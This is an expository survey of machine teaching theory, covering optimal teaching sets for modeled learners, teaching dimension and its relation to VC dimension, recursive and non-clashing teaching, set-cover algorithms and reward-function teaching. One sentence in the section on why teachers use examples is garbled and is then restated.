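# Machine teaching theory and the optimal teaching of a modeled learner

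## What it means to teach a learner you have a model of

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher should choose examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the answer. The teacher also has a model of the learner, meaning a description of how the learner turns examples into beliefs or behavior, and uses it to work out which examples will bring the learner to the answer at the least cost. Either party can be a person or a program. A tutoring program picks exercises for a student, or a person picks documents to train a text classifier. An attacker who slips doctored records into a company's training data is formally a teacher too, one with a bad lesson in mind. (The name "machine teaching" also covers a separate subject, which Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, define as research on making people more productive at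 building machine learning models.)

The target is what the teacher wants the learner to end up with, which may be a concept, a number or a skill. The teaching set is the examples the teacher gives.

### A threshold on a line

A learner has to find a threshold, θ*, between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. It knows that numbers in this range are white if they are below the threshold and black otherwise. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) opened with this example, and *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) used it again to compare three ways of learning.

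In passive learning, the learner sees numbers drawn uniformly at random from the interval, along with their colors. It can conclude only that the threshold lies between the highest white number and the lowest black number seen so far. After n draws, the nearest number on each side of the threshold is typically about 1/n away, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. Nearly all of these examples are redundant, because once the learner has seen that 0.29 is white, a white example at 0.2 gives it no new information about the threshold.

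An active learner chooses the numbers and asks for their colors. It should ask about 0.5 first. If 0.5 is black, the threshold is no higher than 0.5, and the learner should ask about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so ten answers narrow it to a length of 1/1,024, just under 0.001.

A teacher who knows θ* needs two examples, a white one at θ* − 0.0005 and a black one at θ* + 0.0005. Any threshold that agrees with both lies within 0.001 of the true one. For an error of one in a million, a learner given random examples needs about a million of them and an active learner needs about 20 questions, while the teacher still needs only two examples. The active learner has to search for the boundary, which the teacher already knows.

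Whether two examples are enough depends on what the learner considers possible. Suppose the learner also thought that black might cover only a segment of the line, with white again further up. The same two examples would then locate the lower end of the segment but not the upper end, and the teacher would need a third, a black example at 1. Two examples are also enough only if the learner can tell 0.2995 from 0.3005. Zhu considers a learner with poor perception, for whom two examples take more effort the closer together they are. The best pair for this learner is a definite distance apart, because a closer pair would be more accurate in theory but too hard to take in.

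### The general problem

Write D for the teaching set, A for the learner's rule, and θ̂ for the state the learner reaches. In the form that Zhu and colleagues give it, the teacher's problem is:

> minimize over D: TeachingRisk(θ̂) + c · TeachingCost(D)
>
> subject to: θ̂ = A(D)

TeachingRisk measures how far the learner's final state is from what the teacher wanted. TeachingCost measures the burden of the lesson, often just the number of examples, though some examples may be harder on a student than others. The weight c converts burden into units of risk. The second line makes this a teaching problem, because the teacher cannot set θ̂ directly and has to accept what the learner's rule produces from the lesson. Since that rule is often itself a minimization (the learner looks for the parameters that best fit D), one optimization sits inside another, and the whole is usually called a bilevel,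 or two-level, problem.

Two variants turn one of the terms into a constraint. The teacher can minimize the teaching cost while keeping the risk below some ε, as in the threshold example, or minimize the risk within a budget B.

In this formula, the teacher knows the desired parameters from the start and searches over possible data sets, including how large they should be. Zhu warns against reading it as ordinary model fitting with a penalty for complexity, which it resembles. Model fitting searches over parameters while the data stay fixed. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, describe computing an optimal training set as an open problem in general, and especially difficult when no explicit formula links the training set to what the learner learns from it.

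A teacher sometimes does best by showing the learner nothing. In another of Zhu's examples, the learner initially considers two bell curves equally likely, one centered at −1/4 and the other at +1/4, both with variance 1/2. The teacher wants it to settle on the left one and may show any numbers between −d and d, with a penalty of c for each. Every example should be −d, the allowed value that most favors the left curve, and the best number of copies is (1/d) · log(d/c − 1), rounded, or zero if that is negative. With d = 1 and c = 0.1, the teacher shows −1 twice. With the same d and a c of 0.5 or more, the teacher shows nothing and leaves the learner undecided, because the penalty for even one example outweighs its benefit.

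### Why use examples at all

Zhu assumes that the teacher can influence the learner only through examples, so a teacher who knows θ* cannot simply hand it over. Zhu and colleagues defend this assumption with several cases. A geologist who can sort igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks cannot copy the dividing lines from her head into a student's, so she shows the student well-chosen rocks. An attacker who wants certain spam to get past a filter usually cannot edit the filter, but can send it emails, which the filter learns from. Other teachers know everything about how the target behaves but cannot write it down. For example, someone who wants a program to extract certain facts from web pages can recognize every right and wrong extraction without knowing what the program's parameters should be.

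With human students the assumption seems to me-ter out only part of what teachers do, since a real geologist also explains.

 That is, the assumption leaves out explanation in words, which is a large part of how people teach one another.

Zhu and colleagues also describe teaching in terms of coding theory. The target is a message, the learner's rule is a fixed decoder, and the teacher looks for the shortest code that decodes to the right message. Whether a code works depends on the decoder. One accurate point is enough to teach the slope of a line through the origin if the learner fits the data as closely as it can. If the learner also pulls its estimates toward zero, as many statistical methods do to guard against noise, it will learn too small a slope from the same point.

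### Models of the learner

The simplest model is the version-space learner, which starts with a set of hypotheses and discards every one that disagrees with an example, as the learner in the threshold example does. A single contradicting example eliminates a hypothesis permanently, which is a strong assumption about human learners.

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, use a softer version, the score-keeping learner. Each hypothesis h has a starting score Q₀(h). An example that contradicts h multiplies its score by (1 − η), and an example that agrees with h leaves the score alone. After a teaching set S, then:

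> Q(h | S) = Q₀(h) · (1 − η)^m, where m is the number of examples in S that h gets wrong

To act, the learner draws a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its score. The learning rate η is above 0 and at most 1. At η = 1, a single contradiction reduces a hypothesis's score to zero, so the learner becomes a version-space learner that picks at random among the hypotheses not yet contradicted.

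The change makes the threshold lesson much longer. Suppose the learner has 1,000 evenly spaced candidate thresholds with equal scores, and η is 1/2. The teacher shows the usual pair of examples, half a step to either side of the target. Each wrong candidate disagrees with one of the two examples, so its score halves, and the learner picks the right threshold only about once in 500 draws. By the formula, the teacher has to show the pair 17 times, or 34 examples in all, before the learner picks correctly 99 times in 100.

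A parameter-fitting learner adjusts a set of numbers, such as the slope of a line, instead of choosing from a list of hypotheses. It chooses the values θ that minimize its total error on the teaching set, usually plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large values. Examples are ridge regression (line fitting with this penalty) and support vector machines (classifiers that maximize the gap between two groups).

The gradient learner has adjustable numbers too, but it takes one step per example instead of solving for the best fit. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, write the step as:

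> wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ · ∂ℓ(⟨wₜ, x⟩, y)/∂w

Here w is the learner's current parameters, (x, y) is the example, ℓ is the error on it, η is the learning rate, or step size, and the derivative gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Suppose the target is a slope of 1, the learner starts at 0, the error is half the squared difference, and η is 0.1. Repeated accurate examples at x = 1 move the slope to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each time. A parameter-fitting learner without a penalty would reach 1 after the first example.

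The last learner is Bayesian and holds a probability for every hypothesis. After seeing the examples, it multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of those examples if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Zhu shows that the version-space learner is a special case with equal priors and error-free labels. He also points out that Bayesian learners typically treat their examples as independent random draws, even when a teacher has chosen them. The other learners described here don't account for the teacher's choice either.

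### Sets, sequences and hidden learners

For most of these models, a lesson is a set of examples whose order doesn't matter. A score-keeping learner multiplies the same factors in any order, and a parameter-fitting learner sees all its examples at once. For a gradient learner, a lesson is a sequence, because the effect of each example depends on the learner's current parameters. Zhu and colleagues note that people are sensitive to order too, which is one reason to prefer sequential models of human students. Another is that a teacher who gives one example at a time can observe the results and adapt. In the setting of Liu and colleagues, the teacher observes the learner and picks one example each round, while the learner asks nothing. The number of rounds needed then depends on the learning algorithm as well as the kind of model it fits, so two learners that both fit a straight line may need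 lessons of different lengths.

The amount a teacher must know varies just as widely. The two-example threshold lesson works on any learner that assumes a threshold and fits its examples. The teacher in Devidze and colleagues' account needs to know far more to compute the best set for a score-keeping learner: the target, the correct labels, the starting scores, the learning rate, the hypotheses and the features the learner uses to describe each example. Liu and colleagues call a teacher omniscient if it knows the learner's features, model, error measure and algorithm, and their omniscient teacher also tracks the learner's parameters from round to round.

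At the other end is the black-box learner, whose hypotheses and learning rule are hidden, so the teacher sees only its answers. Between the two, a teacher might know that a student runs ridge regression but not know the penalty weight λ. Zhu and colleagues observe that no finite teaching set can then guarantee the exact target. The teacher can still give a few examples, ask for a prediction on a new item, and infer λ from the reply. Teachers never fully know a human student, and Devidze and colleagues call the assumption that they do "clearly unrealistic". Teachers estimate a student's parameters from expert judgment or the records of earlier students, and an error in the learning rate alone can be enough to make the teaching fail.

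### Origins

Two pairs of researchers began studying the subject independently around 1990. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called a class of concepts teachable by examples if, for each concept in it, some reasonably small sample leads every consistent learner to that concept. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced the teaching dimension, the fewest labeled examples that suffice to single out any concept in a class. Their teacher does not know the learner's algorithm. They contrasted this with the work of Salzberg, Delcher, Heath and Kasif, whose teacher looks for the shortest lesson for one particular algorithm. Much of the later field has taken the second approach. Zhu's 2013 paper combined the learner's loss and the teacher's effort in one formula and recovered the teaching dimension as a special case. Zhu (2015),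 in *Machine Teaching*, defined the field as the search for an optimal training set, given a learning algorithm and a target. That May, Wright (2015), in *Great Innovative Idea*, published Zhu's short account of how this could help education. A teacher would assume a cognitive model of the student and work backward from it to the best lesson for that student. As support, Zhu cited a preliminary study on teaching people categories.

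## Teaching dimension, the fewest examples that identify a concept

In the setting of Goldman and Kearns, a concept labels every item in some domain as positive or negative, and a concept class C is the collection of concepts the learner considers possible. A teaching set for a concept c is a set of labeled examples that agrees with c and with no other concept in C. The definition of the teaching dimension then has two steps:

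> TD(c) = the number of examples in the smallest teaching set for c
>
> TD(C) = the largest value of TD(c) for any c in C

The teacher may use a different teaching set for each target, and TD(C) is the length of the lesson for the hardest one.

Any learner that chooses only concepts consistent with the examples must choose c, because no other concept fits them. Goldman and Kearns required this to rule out collusion. Otherwise, a teacher and a learner could number the items and the concepts beforehand and agree that showing item 7, whatever its label, means "concept 7". With enough items, every lesson would need only one example, and the measure would be useless.

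### At most one poisonous mushroom

Suppose a basket holds n mushrooms, and the learner knows that at most one is poisonous. There are n + 1 concepts, one for each mushroom that might be poisonous and one in which all are safe. As sets of poisonous mushrooms, these are the n one-element subsets of the basket and the empty set.

If the third mushroom is poisonous, the teacher only needs to show that mushroom with the label "poisonous", because it is safe under every other concept. If all the mushrooms are safe, every example is labeled "safe" and eliminates only the concept in which that mushroom is poisonous. The teacher therefore has to show all n mushrooms to eliminate the n wrong concepts, and the teaching dimension of the class is n. With 100 mushrooms, 100 of the 101 possible targets need one example each, and the all-safe target needs 100.

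No class of this size can have a larger teaching dimension. Each wrong concept differs from the target on at least one item, so a teacher never needs more than |C| − 1 examples, where |C| is the number of concepts. Goldman and Kearns also proved that when a class reaches this maximum, removing one particular concept reduces its teaching dimension to 1. More generally, if the teaching dimension is at least |C| − k, there is a concept whose removal reduces it to k or less. They suggest that a teacher could teach such a concept by first teaching an easier one and then listing the items on which the two differ. A version-space learner couldn't follow that lesson, because the correction contradicts an example it has already used to eliminate the target.

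### Comparison with VC dimension

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the usual measure of how rich a concept class is. It is the size of the largest set of items that the class shatters, meaning that for every way of labeling those items, some concept in the class produces exactly those labels. The larger the VC dimension, the more random examples a learner needs to become approximately right.

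The mushroom class has a VC dimension of 1, because any single mushroom can be safe or poisonous but no concept makes two of them poisonous. By this measure the class is about as easy to learn as a class can be, yet its teaching dimension is n. The two numbers differ because a learner who sees random examples is allowed a small error, while a teacher must get the learner to identify the concept exactly. If the random mushrooms have all been safe so far, the learner can guess that every mushroom is safe. That guess is wrong about at most one mushroom, and if the learner would meet that mushroom often, it has probably met it already.

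Goldman and Kearns built a second class to show the opposite gap. In the version with eight concepts, eight items serve as name tags, and each concept is positive on its own tag and negative on the other seven. Three more items encode the concept's number in binary, so concept 5 (101) labels them positive, negative, positive. The concepts label these three items in all eight possible ways, so the VC dimension is 3. The teaching dimension is 1, because the teacher only has to show the concept's own tag. With n concepts, where n is a power of 2, the VC dimension grows to log₂ n while the teaching dimension stays at 1. No class of n concepts can have a larger gap in this direction, because shattering d items takes at least 2^d concepts.

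So neither quantity bounds the other in general, though one inequality connects them once the size of the class comes in:

> TD(C) ≤ VCD(C) + |C| − 2^VCD(C)

The bound holds because the teacher can first show a largest shattered set, which eliminates all but one of some 2^VCD concepts, and then eliminate the remaining incorrect concepts one at a time. For the mushrooms, the bound is 1 + (n + 1) − 2 = n, which is exactly the teaching dimension.

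For flat boundaries in d dimensions, Zhu and colleagues give a teaching dimension of 2 and a VC dimension of d + 1. The figure of 2 holds for a support vector machine, which places its boundary exactly halfway between the two points it sees. It isn't the teaching dimension in Goldman and Kearns's sense, because a learner that only had to be consistent with the two points could choose any of the many boundaries that separate them.

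The two classes built to separate the measures are contrived, but Goldman and Kearns also worked out lessons for more natural ones, such as rules that join conditions with "and". Suppose each item has five yes/no features, written as a string of 0s and 1s, and the rule is "feature 1 is 0, feature 2 is 1 and feature 5 is 1". The teacher first shows 01001 and 01111 as positive. Features 3 and 4 take both values in these examples, so they cannot matter. The teacher then changes each relevant feature in turn and shows 11001, 00001 and 01000 as negative, which proves that all three conditions are necessary. The lesson uses five of the 32 possible items, and it would still take five if there were a thousand features and only three mattered. In general, a rule with r relevant features takes r + 2 examples, or r + 1 if every feature is relevant.

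Boxes on a grid need similarly few examples. In d dimensions, 2 + 2d are enough, whatever the size of the grid: two opposite corners of the box as positive examples, and one negative example just outside each face.

The teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of questions an active learner needs in the worst case. If a learner identifies the target by asking for labels, the labeled examples it has collected form a teaching set, so some target in C requires at least TD(C) questions. For example, a learner that asks about mushrooms one at a time has to ask about all n when the basket is safe.

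### Worst, average and easiest concepts

In the mushroom class, the n easy concepts need one example each and the hard concept needs n, so the average number of examples per concept is 2n/(n + 1), which is below 2 for a basket of any size. Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, point out that many interesting classes contain the empty set and all the one-element sets. Any such class has a teaching dimension equal to the number of items in the domain, whatever else it contains, so we learn very little about it from the worst case.

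Lee and colleagues studied DNF formulas, which are rules made of clauses joined by "or", where each clause joins conditions with "and". If the learner considers formulas with up to s clauses over n features, the worst-case teaching dimension can be exponential, but the average grows no faster than n times s.

The reason is easiest to see when every condition has the form "feature i is present". A rule that uses all s clauses takes at most (n + 1)s examples, since the teacher can establish each clause separately and the learner allows no more than s. If a rule has fewer clauses, the teacher may also have to exclude every possible extra clause. Suppose there are 100 features and the learner allows up to five clauses. A rule with exactly five takes at most 505 examples. By Lee and colleagues' lower bound, a rule with four clauses of 25 features each takes at least 25⁴, or 390,625. Rules with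 all s clauses vastly outnumber shorter ones when n is large compared with s, so the rules that need the most examples hardly affect the average.

The average counts every concept equally, but a teacher usually has one particular target. In this class, the targets that need many examples are among the simpler rules, which a teacher might well want to teach.

A low VC dimension does not guarantee a low average teaching dimension either, except when the VC dimension is 1. In that case the average stays below a constant, as in the mushroom class. In general, the average can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of concepts, but no faster, as Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues showed in *Witness sets for families of binary vectors*.

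Researchers don't yet know how tightly the VC dimension of a class bounds the teaching set of its easiest concept, the one that needs the fewest examples. In a finite class of VC dimension 1, some concept always has a teaching set of one example. For VC dimension d, the best proven bound on the number of examples the easiest concept needs is proportional to d², and the conjectured bound is proportional to d (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025, *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*).

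### Finding a smallest teaching set

The proof for rules joined by "and" provides a teaching set, but for an arbitrary class the teacher has to search for one. Goldman and Kearns showed that this search is the set cover problem, a standard problem in computer science. Given a list of objects and a collection of sets, the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every object. In teaching, the objects are the wrong hypotheses, each possible example corresponds to the set of hypotheses it eliminates, and a teaching set has to eliminate every wrong hypothesis.

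In one example, four mushrooms are all safe, and a learner considers the true hypothesis and six wrong ones.

| Hypothesis | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| h₁ | poisonous | safe | poisonous | poisonous |
| h₂ | poisonous | safe | poisonous | safe |
| h₃ | poisonous | safe | safe | safe |
| h₄ | safe | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous |
| h₅ | safe | poisonous | poisonous | safe |
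| h₆ | safe | poisonous | safe | safe |
| Wrong hypotheses eliminated by "safe" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

At each step, the greedy algorithm picks the example that eliminates the most remaining hypotheses. It starts with C, which eliminates h₁, h₂, h₄ and h₅. That leaves h₃, which only A eliminates, and h₆, which only B eliminates, so the algorithm adds A and then B, for a total of three examples. But A and B alone eliminate all six hypotheses, and no single example does, so the smallest teaching set has two examples.

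Goldman and Kearns cite Chvátal's proof that greedy always comes within a logarithmic factor of the best cover, and a short argument shows why. Suppose there are m wrong hypotheses (two or more) and the best lesson has k examples. At any stage, those k examples would together eliminate all the remaining wrong hypotheses, so at least one of them would eliminate 1/k or more. Greedy's next choice eliminates at least as many. After t examples, at most m(1 − 1/k)^t wrong hypotheses remain, which is below 1 once t reaches k · ln m. In the table, this guarantees a lesson of at most four examples. With 1,000 wrong hypotheses and a best lesson of five examples, it guarantees at most 35.

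No fast algorithm is likely to offer a much better guarantee. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that it is NP-hard even to get within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the smallest cover, for every ε above zero, where n is the number of objects. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), Moshkovitz had reached this threshold by assuming a conjecture, and Dinur and Steurer proved enough of the conjecture for the argument to hold. The result carries over to teaching because one can rewrite any set cover problem as a teaching problem, with a target that is negative everywhere and one hypothesis for each object.

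This applies to the worst class, and particular classes can be much easier, as the rules joined by "and" are. The greedy method is also limited in practice because it needs a list of hypotheses to count. With 50 features there are 3⁵⁰ rules joined by "and", far too many to list.

The general bounds on the easiest concept in a class also come from a greedy method, but this one chooses the labels as well as the items, and so settles on a target as it goes. It can add k labeled items at a time instead of one. In the mushroom table, looking at pairs would have found A and B immediately. Compton and colleagues constructed classes on which the method does badly when k is small. With k = 1, the teaching set it finds can grow with the logarithm of the number of concepts, even in a class of rectangles whose VC dimension is at most 4. Some dependence on the size of the class persists until k reaches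 a certain fraction of d. These classes do contain concepts with short teaching sets, so they do not refute the conjecture, but they show that a sharper analysis of the greedy method with small k cannot prove it.

### Set cover for teaching reward functions

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses set cover to teach an artificial agent a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. The agent tries to collect the highest total score, but has to infer the scores from feedback. It assumes that each score is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal and contact with lava, so the target is a list of weights, w.

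The teacher can demonstrate a good route, compare two routes, correct a route the agent took, or press an emergency stop. If the teacher never errs, each piece of feedback yields one or more inequalities:

> w · (Φ(better route) − Φ(worse route)) ≥ 0

Φ adds up the features along a route, with later steps counting for less. Each inequality eliminates all the weights on one side of a plane.

There are infinitely many possible weights, so the teacher cannot list the wrong ones. Larian and colleagues instead list every distinct inequality that the available feedback could produce in any of the training environments, and treat these inequalities as the objects to cover. Their algorithm first picks environments greedily, each time taking the one that offers the most uncovered inequalities. It then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

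The choice of environment matters because some weights cannot be taught in some environments. If no route in a layout touches lava, no amount of feedback there will teach the agent how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that when a second environment offers differences between routes that the first cannot produce, even unlimited feedback in the first cannot rule out every wrong weight.

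They tested the method on simulated learners in two kinds of grid world, with 50 layouts of each kind, ten of them held out for testing. They compared it with a teacher who drew the same amount of feedback at random across environments. On the held-out layouts, agents taught by the two-stage method earned as much reward as an ideal agent in the plain grids and almost as much in the lava grids. Agents taught at random did worse in both. The savings in environments were smaller. With demonstrations in the plain grids, the method used 4.3 environments on average against 5.2 for random teaching, and with corrections in the lava grids it used 6.9 against 7.0.

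Random teaching chooses neither the environments nor the feedback, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from having two stages. The learner also may not need every inequality covered, because some follow from combinations of others.

The best kind of feedback depended on how much the teacher could give. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, because each one implies that the chosen actions are better than all the alternatives along the way. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because the teacher can compare any two routes, including two bad ones.

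### What the teacher has to know about the learner

As in the threshold example, the length of the lesson depends on what the learner considers possible, and here the difference can be large. If the learner thinks that up to two of the n mushrooms might be poisonous, teaching that only one is takes n examples instead of one, because the teacher must also show that each of the others is safe.

The learner must also eliminate hypotheses without error. In a smallest teaching set, each example rules out at least one wrong hypothesis that no other example rules out, since otherwise the teacher could drop it. A learner who misses or forgets a single example therefore cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis.

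The target must also be in the class. If the learner is certain that exactly one mushroom is poisonous when all are safe, a full set of correct examples rules out every concept the learner considers possible, and the theory doesn't specify what the learner would believe next. Larian and colleagues make the corresponding assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has. Their teacher also knows the true weights and exactly how each training environment works.

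Goldman and Kearns themselves objected that some concepts that seem easy to teach, such as the basket of only safe mushrooms, are extremely hard to teach under the model, because the teacher must succeed with every consistent learner. A person who saw a helpful teacher show only safe mushrooms would soon suspect that there were no poisonous ones. Later models, including recursive and non-clashing teaching, let the learner use the fact that a teacher chose the examples.

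## Teaching a learner who knows the examples were chosen to help

Under Goldman and Kearns's model, teaching that a basket of n mushrooms is safe takes n examples, because the learner rules out a concept only when an example contradicts it. Suppose instead that teacher and learner have agreed that the teacher will show the poisonous mushroom if there is one. A learner who has seen no poisonous mushroom can then conclude that there isn't one. The teacher can show a single safe mushroom, or nothing, and no target needs more than one example, however large the basket.

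The examples do the same work as before. The saving comes from what the learner knows about the teacher, namely that a different target would have led to a different lesson. (A learner might also work this out by reasoning about a helpful teacher's likely choices, which Bayesian models describe.)

### Collusion

A model that allows conventions must still exclude collusion, such as the numbering code in which item 7 stands for concept 7. Researchers have no general definition of collusion, but most models of teaching follow a rule that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. Under this rule, the teacher's labels must be correct, and a learner who identifies a concept from its lesson must still identify it after seeing any further correct examples of that concept.

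Suppose the teacher shows mushroom 1, which is safe, to mean that mushroom 2 is poisonous, and shows mushroom 3, also safe, to mean that mushroom 4 is poisonous. The rule excludes this convention. If the learner sees both 1 and 3 labeled safe, the labels are correct whether the poisonous mushroom is 2 or 4. The rule therefore requires the learner to conclude that it is 2 and also that it is 4, which is impossible because only one mushroom is poisonous. The convention of showing the poisonous mushroom satisfies the rule, since seeing safe mushrooms as well never changes the learner's conclusion.

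### Recursive teaching

Zilles and colleagues introduced recursive teaching in 2011. The teacher first finds the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, assigns them those sets, and removes them from the class. Some of the remaining concepts are now easier to teach, because the examples must distinguish them from fewer alternatives. The teacher repeats these steps with the remaining concepts until the class is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set assigned.

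In the mushroom class, the n concepts with one poisonous mushroom come first, and each needs one example. Only the all-safe concept then remains, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, while the ordinary teaching dimension is n.

The learner has to know the order in which the teacher removed the concepts, because a lesson from a late round may also fit concepts from earlier rounds. The learner picks the fitting concept that the teacher removed last. For example, a single safe mushroom fits the all-safe concept and n − 1 others, and the learner picks all-safe because the teacher removed it last.

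### Preference-based teaching

In preference-based teaching, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2017, the learner prefers some concepts to others, with no cycles in its preferences, and chooses its favorite among the concepts that fit the examples. The teacher therefore has to rule out only the other concepts that the learner doesn't rank below the target. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples the hardest target needs under the ranking that minimizes that number.

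For a finite class, this always equals the recursive teaching dimension, because the order of removal can serve as the ranking, with the last concept as the favorite. Preferences also work on some infinite classes where the recursive procedure cannot begin. Suppose each concept is a stretch of the number line one unit long that includes its left end but not its right. No finite set of examples identifies one of these stretches, because sliding it a tiny distance can always give another that fits them all, so there is no easiest concept to remove first. But if the learner prefers the fitting stretch furthest to the right, the teacher can show just the left end as a positive example, because every other stretch containing that point starts further left.

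### Non-clashing teaching

Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, asked how short lessons can get if Goldman and Mathias's rule is the only restriction. Write T(C) for the teaching set of concept C. Two concepts clash if each of them fits both teaching sets:

> C and C′ clash if C fits T(C′) and C′ fits T(C)

The non-clashing teaching dimension is the smallest k for which the teacher can give every concept a correct teaching set of at most k examples without any clash.

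Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that a set of lessons is free of clashes exactly when some learner can use it within the rule. If two concepts clash, their combined lessons fit both, so the learner would have to name two different concepts from the same examples, as in the mushroom code above. If no concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits all the examples and whose own teaching set is among them. At most one concept can qualify, and further correct examples don't change which one it is. So no model that obeys the rule can have a lower teaching dimension than the clash-free model.

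Two mushrooms, x₁ and x₂, are enough to show the gain. The learner thinks any combination of safe (0) and poisonous (1) is possible, which gives four concepts. The concept 01 means that x₁ is safe and x₂ is poisonous, and the example (x₁, 0) shows that x₁ is safe.

| Target | Teaching set | Other concept that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (x₁, 0) | 01 |
| 01 | (x₂, 1) | 11 |
| 11 | (x₁, 1) | 10 |
| 10 | (x₂, 0) | 00 |

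One example per concept is enough. Each lesson fits the target and one other concept, but the lesson for that other concept doesn't fit the target. For instance, the lesson for 00 is (x₁, 0), which also fits 01. If the target were 01, the teacher would have shown x₂ as poisonous, which doesn't fit 00, so a learner who sees (x₁, 0) concludes that the target is 00.

Recursive teaching needs two examples. Each example fits two of the four concepts, so no concept can be taught first with just one. Ranking the concepts doesn't help either, because the table requires the learner to choose 00 over 01, 01 over 11, 11 over 10, and 10 over 00, and no ranking can contain that cycle.

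With m mushrooms and every combination possible, the teacher can split them into pairs and use the same code on each pair, so ten mushrooms take five examples instead of ten. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that m/2 examples, rounded up, is the best possible. If two concepts differ on only one mushroom, at least one of their lessons must include it. Each concept has m such neighbors, so the lessons must contain at least m/2 examples on average.

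### How these measures relate to VC dimension

The ordinary teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. The recursive teaching dimension can also be far below it, since the classes with name tags still need only one example per concept, but it cannot be arbitrarily far above. Removing concepts never raises the VC dimension, so a VC-based bound on the number of examples the easiest concept needs holds in every round. Hu and colleagues proved in 2017 that a class of VC dimension d has a recursive teaching dimension of at most about 39.4d² − 3.6d. For d = 2, the bound is about 150 examples per concept, which is probably very loose. Nobody knows whether the best possible bound is proportional to d.

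The recursive teaching dimension of a class can exceed its VC dimension. Manfred Warmuth found a class of ten concepts on five items with a VC dimension of 2 and a recursive teaching dimension of 3, but its non-clashing dimension is only 2. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked the other known classes in which the recursive teaching dimension exceeds the VC dimension, and the non-clashing dimension did not exceed it in any of them. They also proved that it never does in a maximum class, which has as many concepts as its VC dimension and number of items allow. The main open question about non-clashing teaching is whether the non-clashing dimension exceeds the VC dimension in any finite class.

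Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to have proved that the no-clash teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension. For a class of VC dimension d, they repeatedly find a set of d labeled examples that fits exactly one of the remaining concepts, assign the set to that concept and remove the concept. This is a form of recursive teaching, and the proof depends on a lemma that such a set always exists. If the lemma were true, the recursive teaching dimension could never exceed the VC dimension, but Warmuth's class is a counterexample. That class has VC dimension 2, and every way of labeling any two items fits at least two concepts, so the procedure cannot take its first step. The inequality for no-clash teaching may still be true, and Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still list the question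 as open.

*On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD*, by Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, uses a different model of teaching, in which the VC dimension bounds the number of examples. If their model obeyed Goldman and Mathias's rule, this bound would also settle the question about non-clashing teaching, because non-clashing teaching never needs more examples than a model that obeys the rule.

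### Sample compression

Part of the interest in these bounds comes from an older problem. A sample compression scheme takes any set of labeled examples of a concept and keeps only a few of them, from which a fixed procedure must recover the labels of all the rest. For thresholds on a line, one example is enough. From a thousand numbers colored white below the threshold and black above it, the scheme keeps the lowest black one. The procedure then colors everything below that number white and everything else black, which is correct for the whole sample. (If there is no black number, the scheme keeps nothing and the procedure colors everything white.)

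Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so here the scheme's size equals the VC dimension. Researchers have asked since the 1980s whether every class has a scheme no larger than its VC dimension, or at least proportional to it in size, and the question is still open. Moran and Yehudayoff proved that every class with finite VC dimension has a scheme of bounded size.

Compressing the complete list of a concept's labels resembles teaching because it leaves a few examples from which the concept can be recovered. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed for either one doesn't bound the number needed for the other. If five items can have any combination of labels, a compression scheme needs to keep at most two examples, while non-clashing teaching needs three. The best compression schemes for this class therefore produce lessons that collude. Conversely, a class with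 name tags can be taught with one example per concept, but any compression scheme for it must keep more than a fifth of the VC dimension. Khazaliya and Kuske leave open whether better bounds on non-clashing teaching could lead to smaller compression schemes.

### Finding non-clashing lessons

Recursive lessons are easy to compute when the number of examples allowed, k, is small. A program lists the possible sets of k labeled examples, finds a set that fits only one remaining concept, removes that concept and repeats. Removing one concept never prevents the program from removing another later, because it only leaves fewer concepts for the examples to rule out.

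Non-clashing lessons depend on one another, so the program has to choose them together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether one example per concept is enough.

Later researchers have asked whether the problem gets easier when the concepts come from a graph, which is a set of points with some pairs connected by edges. Each concept is the closed neighborhood of a point, meaning the point itself and every point directly connected to it. Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) point out in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* that any finite concept class can be represented this way. One creates a point for each item and each concept, connects all the concept points to one another, and connects each concept point to the items that are positive under it. The general problem is therefore no easier in this form, and any improvement has to come from restricting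 the graph.

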